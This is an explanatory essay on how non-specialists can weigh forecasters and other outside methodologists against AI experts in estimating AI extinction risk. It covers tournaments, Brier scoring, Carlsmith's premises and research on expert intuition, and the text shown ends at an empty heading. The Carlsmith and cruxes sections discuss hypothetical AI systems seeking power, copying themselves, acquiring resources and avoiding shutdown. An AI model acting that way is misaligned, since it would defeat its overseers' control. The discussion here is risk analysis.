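# How to weigh outside methodologists against domain experts in disputes about AI risk

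## Who the parties are and what they disagree about

Disputes about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are often between people who do research or technical work on AI and people who judge their claims using a general method from outside the field, such as forecasting, statistics, economics or mathematical modelling. The two groups criticise each other in print. Most of the people who have to act on these claims (officials, journalists, funders, voters) are trained in neither AI nor the outside methods, so they need some way to decide how much weight to give each side.

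In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which it asked 169 people about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Some were specialists in these subjects and the rest were generalists with strong forecasting records. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median generalist put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. They gave these forecasts at the end of the tournament, after participants had argued for four months and been offered money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

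The gap between the two numbers could mean that the specialists saw a danger the generalists didn't know enough to see. It could also mean that the generalists, who had good track records, declined to follow specialists who had chosen their field because the danger alarmed them.

### The outside methodologists

An outside methodologist is a critic whose expertise is in a general method rather than in the field under dispute. Four kinds are common in arguments about AI risk.

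Forecasters are the most visible outside methodologists. A superforecaster is a generalist chosen for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions with short horizons. The label comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, where the generalists in the 2022 tournament had earned it.

Statisticians examine how a number was produced, including who answered, how the question was worded, and what the median leaves out. Such checking does not require a statistics degree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented a new panel survey of AI experts, misdescribed the responses to one question whose answer depended on what other panel members would say. Critics, including a blogger who writes as titotal, pointed out the error, and the institute reworded its report.

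Economists study what the rest of the economy does with a new technology. They can accept nearly everything AI researchers say about the technology and still reject the forecast. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI capabilities to grow explosively, but think economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

Physicists who build models professionally treat a forecast of AI progress like any other model. They look for the equation, ask whether the data determine its parameters, and vary the inputs to see how much the answer changes. The change can be large. In 2020 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published a model of when AI would transform the world economy, with a median date of 2050. When the Forecasting Research Institute ran the same model with the superforecasters' median inputs, the result was around 2090, according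 to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

Outsiders are not always sceptics. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reported on hundreds of economists who admitted that they could see little of AI's effects. Superforecasters can also be more worried than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62%.

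### The AI experts

A domain expert is someone who does research or technical work in the field the claim is about. For AI risk, this covers machine-learning researchers, who build and train the systems; safety researchers, who study how systems come to behave in ways their makers did not intend and how to prevent it; and policy specialists, who work on regulation, security and the conduct of companies and states.

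None of these groups is expert on AI catastrophe in the way that volcanologists are expert on eruptions. No AI catastrophe has happened for them to study, and the claim that one will happen draws on many subjects. The teams in the 2022 tournament argued about whether AI progress would continue, whether an AI system could reach people in very remote places, whether governments would regulate in time, and whether institutions would hand over critical systems. Someone who trains large models may have thought hard about the first question but no more than a layperson about the others.

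Survey organisers therefore have to choose whom to count as experts, and they choose differently. In the 2022 tournament, analysts sorted applicants by publications and work history. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, later wrote that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, quotes his account at length. The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, LEAP, draws on AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) instead treats academic economists, employees of AI companies and AI policy researchers as separate groups. The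 3% figure attributed to experts is thus the median forecast of 29 people chosen in a particular way.

Individuals can also be both insiders and outsiders. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, now leads research at the AI company Anthropic, as Cole (2026) describes in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. He is a domain expert on wages and growth, where most machine-learning researchers are outsiders, but an outsider on how a neural network learns, where they are the experts. It is therefore safer to call someone an insider or outsider on a particular claim than in general.

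### What each side says about the other

Criticism runs in both directions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and the economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what a sensible estimate of such a thing would even look like. From the other direction Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, along with the general public, had underestimated AI progress the most. (Todd writes about AI risk and does not work in a laboratory.)

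The critics sometimes have support from the people they criticise. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called a figure of 10% "not unreasonable" but added, as Harford notes, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

The two camps also agree on more than their extinction forecasts suggest. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project with 22 people, some very concerned about AI and some sceptical. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), the institute's research director said that both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, defined as AI that is better than humans at 95% or more of economically relevant kinds of thinking work. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. Much of their disagreement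 is about what happens after such systems exist, and how soon.

### Probability forecasts and how to score them

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0% and 100% to a defined event with a deadline. Many expert predictions lack both the definition and the deadline. Harford gives the example of a pundit who warns that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis", a claim that no later event could clearly refute. Tetlock instead tied each forecast to an objective measure and a date, then waited for the outcome. Once the outcome is known, the question has resolved, and researchers can score everyone who answered.

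Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster says "70%" about a hundred events and roughly seventy of them occur, her 70% forecasts are well calibrated. But a forecaster can be well calibrated and know very little, so tournaments also need to score how well forecasters tell likely events from unlikely ones.

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each yes-or-no question, take the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

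Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add the error on "no" to the error on "yes", which doubles every figure.)

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast whether an AI system will pass each of ten tests by the end of the year, and it passes three. Ana knows only that about three tests in ten get passed, so she says 30% every time. Ben can tell that five of the tests are too hard for the system, so he says 0% for those and 60% for the rest.

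| Tests | Result | Ana's forecast | Ana's squared error, each | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared error, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Passed | 30% | 0.49 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 2 | Failed | 30% | 0.09 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 5 | Failed | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0 |
| **Average over all 10** | | | **0.21** | | **0.12** |

Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated. Events that Ana gave a 30% chance happened 30% of the time, and events that Ben gave a 60% chance happened 60% of the time. Ben's score is much better because he knew something about the individual tests.

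The method works less well on rare events. If humanity is still here in 2100, a 3% forecast of extinction will get a Brier score of 0.0009 and a 0.38% forecast will get about 0.00001. Both scores are close to perfect, and the difference would be negligible in an average over a few dozen ordinary questions.

### Base rates and reference classes

Many forecasters begin with a base rate, which is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. This works well where records are long. In his essay on the tournament, Alexander uses the example of natural pandemics. Several centuries of records suggest a chance of about 25% per century, or about 20% for the years left until 2100. Medicine has improved since most of those plagues, so a forecaster should lower that estimate. The specialists estimated 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and Alexander considers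 both figures reasonable given that history.

With AI, the parties disagree about which reference class to use. McCluskey recalls sceptics in the tournament who pointed to earlier technologies, such as the internet, that had done less for economic growth than their promoters predicted. In that class, the people who forecast the largest effects are usually wrong. Another class is recent forecasts of AI progress, where forecasters have usually expected too little, if Todd's scoring is right.

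The choice of reference class matters even more for catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history qualifies, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades. Someone who counts past catastrophes of all kinds will therefore start from a very low probability, while someone who looks for past cases of machines that outperform people at most work will find none and have no base rate at all.

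### Trusting a person and assessing an argument

A reader who comes across Hubinger's "more than 10%" can ask whether Hubinger's estimates deserve belief and whether the reasons for this one are good. Trusting a person means moving towards their conclusion because of what they know and how well they have judged before, without checking the reasoning. Assessing an argument means checking whether its premises are true and whether its conclusion follows, regardless of who made it.

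Public debate mixes the two. Hubinger was backing up Jacob Coxon, who had worked for about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and who wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts Coxon as a witness to what his colleagues think, but sees much less reason to think that staff at these companies understand the world outside their technical specialty. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that commentators assumed the makers of a technology must know best. These are fair reasons to give Coxon's word less weight on extinction, but they don't settle whether the argument for extinction is sound. Marcus addresses that separately by attacking the argument's premises.

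The same distinction keeps a reader from being too impressed by outsiders. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has a Fields Medal and makes no claim to expertise in AI risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls a conversation in January 2025 in which he argued mainly that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now classes his objections from then as "layer-1 arguments", the kind that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. Those replies may be wrong, but even an able critic who has not dealt with them is not yet engaging with the current debate.

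In principle, a reader could assess every argument and trust nobody. The 22 people in the follow-up project came fairly close to trying this. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood one another by the end, but that their estimates hardly converged. Few readers will spend that long. Relying on testimony alone also has a drawback. A policymaker who is given only a probability, which Karger calls a "black box number", can't examine the mechanism behind it or tell what would change the forecaster's mind.

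Most readers will weigh both people's judgement and their arguments, and can easily count the same evidence twice. For example, someone might lower her estimate because superforecasters are sceptical, then lower it again on hearing the reasons that made them sceptical. Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and lowered it to between 20% and 25% in response to the tournament. He stopped there largely because the sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey reported them, struck him as poor. It is legitimate to use people's arguments as evidence of how far to trust them, provided the reader knows she is doing so.

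The checks are easiest to make in a fixed order. The first step is to split the disputed claim into parts that different people can judge. The second is to ask, for each part, whether anyone could have learned to judge it and how much the critic knows about it. The third is to compare the groups' forecasting records on resolved questions and decide what to make of estimates that nobody can score yet. The fourth is to examine the criticism on its merits. The quarrel between economists and AI researchers over growth, and older disputes between other fields, show how the checks work. The corrections for incentives, selection and shared errors come last, along with the weights themselves.

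## Splitting a disputed claim into parts that different people can judge

For AI to cause a catastrophe, several things have to happen, and judging each one takes different knowledge. Someone has to build a capable enough system by the date in question, and someone has to deploy it. The system has to pursue a goal its makers did not intend, or a person has to misuse it. The damage has to grow until more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and society has to fail to stop it in time.

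| Link | Skill that bears on it | Who tends to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability by a date | Knowing how AI systems learn and where they fail; projecting trends | Machine-learning researchers; forecasters, for the dates |
| Deployment | Knowing what new technology costs and how organisations adopt it | Economists; managers in the industries concerned |
| Wrong goals, or misuse | Testing how training shapes behaviour; for misuse, knowing what attackers want and can do | Safety researchers; security analysts |
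| Scale of harm | Knowing the means of killing and how people survive them | Specialists in disease, weapons, food and power supply |
| Failed response | Knowing how governments and companies act in emergencies | Policy specialists; historians; forecasters of politics |

A superforecaster may have a lot of practice judging what governments will do but know little about how neural networks learn, while a machine-learning researcher is often in the opposite position. If both estimate each part of the claim separately, readers can see which of their estimates are based on knowledge.

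The overall probability is the chance of the first link, multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first has happened, then by the chance of the third given the first two, and so on.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this method to the worry that AI systems will seek and gain power over people. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that this would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He used "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without mass death if people permanently lost control of their future.

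His argument concerns what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would achieve.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to rate the same premises, with funding from Open Philanthropy. They first answered alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform and made their final updates in May. Some were also AI experts, so the group was not made up entirely of outsiders. Carlsmith (2023) lists their medians alongside his own figures in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

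| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
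| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with an impact on the order of $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied** | **5%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall figure given** | **5%** | **1%** |

Both columns are older than most of the AI systems now in use, and Carlsmith had already raised his estimate to more than 10% by May 2022. The numbers are still useful for locating the disagreement.

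The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises. Their probabilities for those premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. For the last three, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. The fifth premise contributes most to that gap, because his figure is eight times theirs, compared with about two and a half times on the fourth and sixth.

This affects whose judgment should count. Technical knowledge of AI helps most in judging whether such systems can exist and how hard it is to make them safe, and the superforecasters were already persuaded on both points. They doubted that badly behaved systems would do enormous damage before people reacted, and doubted even more that the damage would become permanent. Whether either happens depends on armies, courts and markets as well as on software, and no single profession studies all of these.

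Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a question of philosophy and ethics, so he was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. If the superforecasters had accepted his estimate of 95% for this premise, the product of their estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5% without any change in what they expected to happen.

Wording also affected the forecasts. The same superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by then. The two terms are defined differently, though Carlsmith questioned whether they differ enough to justify such a gap.

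He moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, their record on such distant questions was less proven, and he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. But he thought he should move a little, because higher estimates from them would have made him more confident. He also acknowledged that good forecasters may be best at weighing considerations against each other, and that this skill might not show in their written arguments.

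### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Some readers suspected that the two sides in the 2022 tournament had never properly engaged with each other. One participant, commenting under Carlsmith's post, recalled that their subgroup barely argued. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a 22-person follow-up in April and May 2023, partly to test this suspicion. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them and what evidence would change their minds.

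*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the two groups, each with 11 people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups is wider than the gap between a typical expert and a typical forecaster.

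The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing on a forum and holding one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They were estimating the chance of extinction, or of a collapse that would leave the world with a tiny economy or fewer than a million people for at least a million years.

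The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public. By the end, each side could describe the other's best arguments much as the other side did. This is moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem, though people can summarise an argument without having considered it fairly.

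Such stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which asked scholars about their own collaborations, classified about 34% of the answers as reporting a change of belief and 24% as reporting none. In the other 41% or so, the scholars said it was complicated.

### Which cruxes would narrow the gap

A crux is a question whose answer would change what someone believes about the main dispute. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 candidates. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer forecasts on four, estimating how likely each event was and what the risk of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The table gives five cruxes with deadlines around 2030. The groups' starting estimates of the risk were 25% and 0.1%.

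| Event | Chance of it (concerned / sceptics) | Risk if it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | Closes about 5% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | Closes under 1% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | Almost none |
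| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to making AI safe | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% | Widens about 2% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | Widens about 10% |

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the best of these, the evaluators' finding, with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If the evaluators found those abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap between them would widen. If the evaluators didn't find them, Yael would drop to 19.4%. Both thought this second outcome more likely, so on average the gap would shrink by about one percentage point. Most of the expected convergence comes from worried people becoming less worried when the evaluators don't find those abilities.

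There is also a mathematical limit on how much a forecaster can expect any crux to change her estimate. Her estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't believe there is more than a 10% chance that she will soon be above 1%, because that alone would raise the average above 0.1%. The researchers add in their summary that if one question could settle such a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

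If the safety researchers changed their minds, the gap between the two groups would widen. The change would be among the most informative events for the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it wouldn't change their estimate at all. Each group expected to learn most from people like itself, and the sceptics' best crux was whether superforecasters would change their minds.

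These figures are rough. When the concerned group estimated what the risk would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, their median was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour's. Nobody forecast how the risk would change if several of the events happened together, which might change people's estimates much more than any single event would.

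### What still divided them in the long run

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But for the years before 2100, the concerned group's estimate was 35% and the sceptics' was 7.6%. For 2200 to 3023, the concerned group's estimate was 1% and the sceptics' was 20%.

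Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, but they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics saying never. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need humans, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to use the technology widely. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% from the concerned group. An economist or an engineer could help judge whether powerful AI would be widely deployed without taking a view on extinction.

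The groups disagreed most about what AI systems would want. The concerned group put the chance of an AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the sceptics put it at 0.02%. The sceptics thought that only a small fraction of the goals a system could have would require getting rid of humanity. The concerned participants replied that almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources and without people in the way. Safety researchers can test parts of this disagreement. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which recasts Carlsmith's premises as claims with separate bodies of evidence, lists a precondition that researchers can check by experiment: some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

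These disagreements came from a difference over evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations. The concerned participants thought past technologies were a poor guide, and pointed instead to the large mammals that died out after humans reached most continents. One of them, under the alias Teshi, noticed that the sceptics listed what must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group listed what must all go right for it to survive.

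### Objections to multiplying premises

Teshi's observation is a problem for anyone who multiplies the probabilities of premises, because the choice of steps can decide the answer. Suppose someone tends to say 80% for any step that sounds plausible. She will put the risk at 26% if she is given six steps to disaster, but at 74% if she is given six steps to safety, because she will then put survival at 26%. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes this criticism of Carlsmith, who asks how catastrophe might be avoided but could instead have asked how the world might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

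Multiplying also compounds the effect of caution about extreme numbers. Six premises at 99% give 94%, but someone who is reluctant to go above 90% on any of them will get 53%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their direct estimate differed from their product. Their overall median of 1% is five times the product of their median estimates for the premises. This bias may explain the gap, but medians can produce such a gap by themselves. If three people rate two premises at 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 10% and 10%, the median for each premise is 10% and the product of the medians is 1%. Their individual products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median product is 9%.

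In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole can also mislead, because it can hide how many things must be true at once. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and in both positive and negative forms. A reader can do the same with any forecast by estimating the risk directly, then from a list of what would have to go wrong, then from a list of what would have to go right. If the estimates are far apart, she should not trust any of them very much.

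Links can also depend on each other. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out hard or easy to control, and two links each have a 90% chance of failing if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each link then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that both fail. The true chance is 41%, because the links tend to fail together. Carlsmith's premises allow for this, since each one assumes those before it, but people answering the questions may forget to assume the earlier ones. They are more likely to forget when different specialists judge different links. A policy specialist asked whether governments would react in time may picture today's chatbots, unless the question tells her to assume a system that has already escaped its makers' control.

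Finally, each chain of premises covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith says AI could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways, and his premises don't include deliberate misuse by people. The sceptics in the 2023 study rated misuse the most likely of three routes to extinction by 2100, at 0.03%, while the concerned group rated it the least likely, at 0.5%. Someone could reject all of Carlsmith's later premises and still worry about AI. Writing a separate chain for each route and adding the results would solve this, as long as any catastrophe that belongs to more than one route is counted only once.

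## When experience or forecasting skill makes for reliable judgement

A machine-learning researcher may have worked on AI for twenty years, and a superforecaster may have answered hundreds of questions about world politics. Whether that experience taught them to judge a particular claim about AI depends on what they practised and how they learned of their mistakes.

### Two conditions for trustworthy intuition

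*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, asks when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed, while Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan for a burning building and needed no other. They were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

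They describe skilled intuition as recognition. Something in the situation acts as a cue, and the cue brings to mind what the expert has learned from similar cases. This works only if two conditions hold:

- The environment is regular enough to contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes.
- The person has had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

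Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant had a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A stock trader may have just as much experience but has no reliable cues to learn, because a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict it.

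A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they get better at spotting favourable bets.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he gave them the disease because he did not wash his hands between patients, and each new case made him more confident in his predictions.

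Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt he knew each one well enough to predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling persisted. How sure an AI researcher or a sceptic sounds is likewise weak evidence that they are right.

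### Which occupations produce reliable experts

In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau argued that researchers disagreed about how competent experts are because they had studied experts in different fields. Those who thought poorly of experts had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, while those who admired them had studied fields such as physics.

In a review cited by Kahneman and Klein, James Shanteau found that experts performed well in astronomy, chess, mathematics, physics, accounting, test flying, insurance analysis and the judging of grain, soil and livestock. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Predictable outcomes and good feedback were more common in the occupations where experts did well.

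Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. An auditor may be good at judging unpaid invoices but much worse at judging signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think most professions have it. So a physicist's good judgement about physics is weak evidence that she has good judgement about AI.

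Methodologists' intuitions can also be unreliable within their own subject. In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked a group of statisticians and other methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, what sample sizes they would choose for various studies. Relying on intuition, they chose badly and failed to apply rules they knew. A statistician's criticism of a survey of AI researchers therefore deserves more weight if she has done the calculation than if she is relying on intuition.

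### Simple rules against specialists

When cues only weakly predict an outcome, a simple formula often does as well as a specialist or better. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical rules. The predicted outcomes included academic success and violence. The rules were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

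William Grove and colleagues published a much larger review in 2000, covering 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine. According to Kahneman and Klein, rules did better in 63 of the studies, specialists did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Some of the rules' largest leads were in diagnosing throat infections and predicting job turnover and suicide attempts. But specialists did at least as well as the rules in just over half the studies, so the common summary that formulas beat experts is a little too strong.

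Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the clinicians' knowledge more consistently.

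An outsider can't simply apply this result to AI risk. To build a reliable rule, a statistician needs a measurable outcome, many similar past cases and fairly stable conditions. Benchmark scores partly meet these requirements, so extending a trend line may well predict them better than a researcher's hunch, at least until companies change how they build their systems. There are no past cases of AI catastrophe from which to build a rule.

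### Tetlock's political experts

In the 1980s Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the cold war disagreed deeply about how it was going. As Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tetlock responded by testing the political and economic predictions of a growing range of experts. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported the results. Harford writes that the specialists were "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps".

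On long-term political questions, experts did no better than untrained people who read newspapers. Simple statistical models that project past rates and trends forward did better than both groups, according to IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023).

Kahneman and Klein attribute the experts' poor forecasts to the difficulty of predicting long-term history. They ask the reader to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The 20th century would have been very different, and nobody could have predicted how. If long-term history is that unpredictable, specialists could fail to forecast it and still understand their countries well. Outsiders would have no advantage either, and the newspaper readers only matched the experts.

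### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's next project used shorter-term questions, and forecasters did much better. From 2010 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, paid several teams of researchers to compete at forecasting world events. Each team recruited its own forecasters, and all the teams answered the same questions, most of which resolved within a few weeks or months. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) gives examples of the more than 200 questions: the price of oil, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe.

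The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won IARPA's forecasting tournament. Its best methods gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, though that figure depends on how many of the questions were easy.

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, attribute the success to training people to use base rates and resist common biases, putting them in teams, and identifying the superforecasters and giving their answers more weight. The tournament supplied the clear and fairly quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein say people need, which pundits and many officials seldom get.

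*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that political knowledge was one of the main predictors of accuracy in a tournament about politics, along with cognitive ability, open-mindedness, time spent on each question and frequent updating. The best "generalists" were therefore to some extent well-informed amateurs. Few of the people who now forecast AI catastrophe on the strength of their record in such tournaments will know machine learning as well as those generalists knew politics.

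### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepted messages. People have repeated the figure since, often as proof that good generalists beat experts who have secret information.

The comparison usually cited in support comes from Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues. They used 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. One competitor was the project's best forecasting method. The other was a prediction market on the intelligence services' classified network, where analysts traded in points and the price of a bet served as the probability. The project was 34.7% more accurate. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, in *Comparing Superforecasting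 and the Intelligence Community*, point out that fewer than a fifth of these questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so his figure may have come from somewhere else. (Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project.)

The project's winning method drew on a large pool of forecasters, most of them ordinary participants rather than superforecasters. An algorithm gave more weight to people with better records, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Goldstein's group chose this algorithm after seeing the results, though several others came within 2% of it.

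The analysts may not have been domain experts on the questions they answered, because the roughly 4,300 people who used the classified market over its lifetime picked their own questions. In a comment on Leech and Yagudin's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a forecasting researcher noted that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble.

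Leech and Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, also looked for a fairer comparison. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. In their later article for IFP, they put the outsiders' lead at 10%, which was not statistically significant. A simple average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

They attributed part of the 35% lead to the way the project combined its forecasts, since markets work badly when few people trade. But Atanasov (2024), using data from a large forecasting competition, found that a market and polls of forecasters working in teams were statistically tied. Small groups of elite forecasters beat larger groups under both systems. Some of the project's lead may therefore have come from identifying good forecasters by their records, which the intelligence services could also have done with their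 own analysts.

Indirect evidence suggests that superforecasters alone would have won. The following year they had their own market, which was about as accurate as the project's winning algorithm on the same questions. But nobody has published a direct contest between them and the analysts' market. The 34.7% result shows that a well-selected crowd without secret information, its forecasts combined well, can beat a loosely organised market of people who have it, but it is weak evidence that generalists beat specialists on the specialists' own subjects.

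Comparisons with written intelligence reports are weaker evidence still. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found that the analysts' market was more accurate than traditional reports. Since such reports tend to use phrases like "a fair chance", five readers had to guess the probabilities the writers meant. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also gave more accurate estimates for the reports. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.98, so the study may largely have measured the readers' forecasting accuracy instead of the reports'. A paper that says AI "could plausibly" cause a disaster is just as hard to score for accuracy.

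### Forecasters and experts on the same questions

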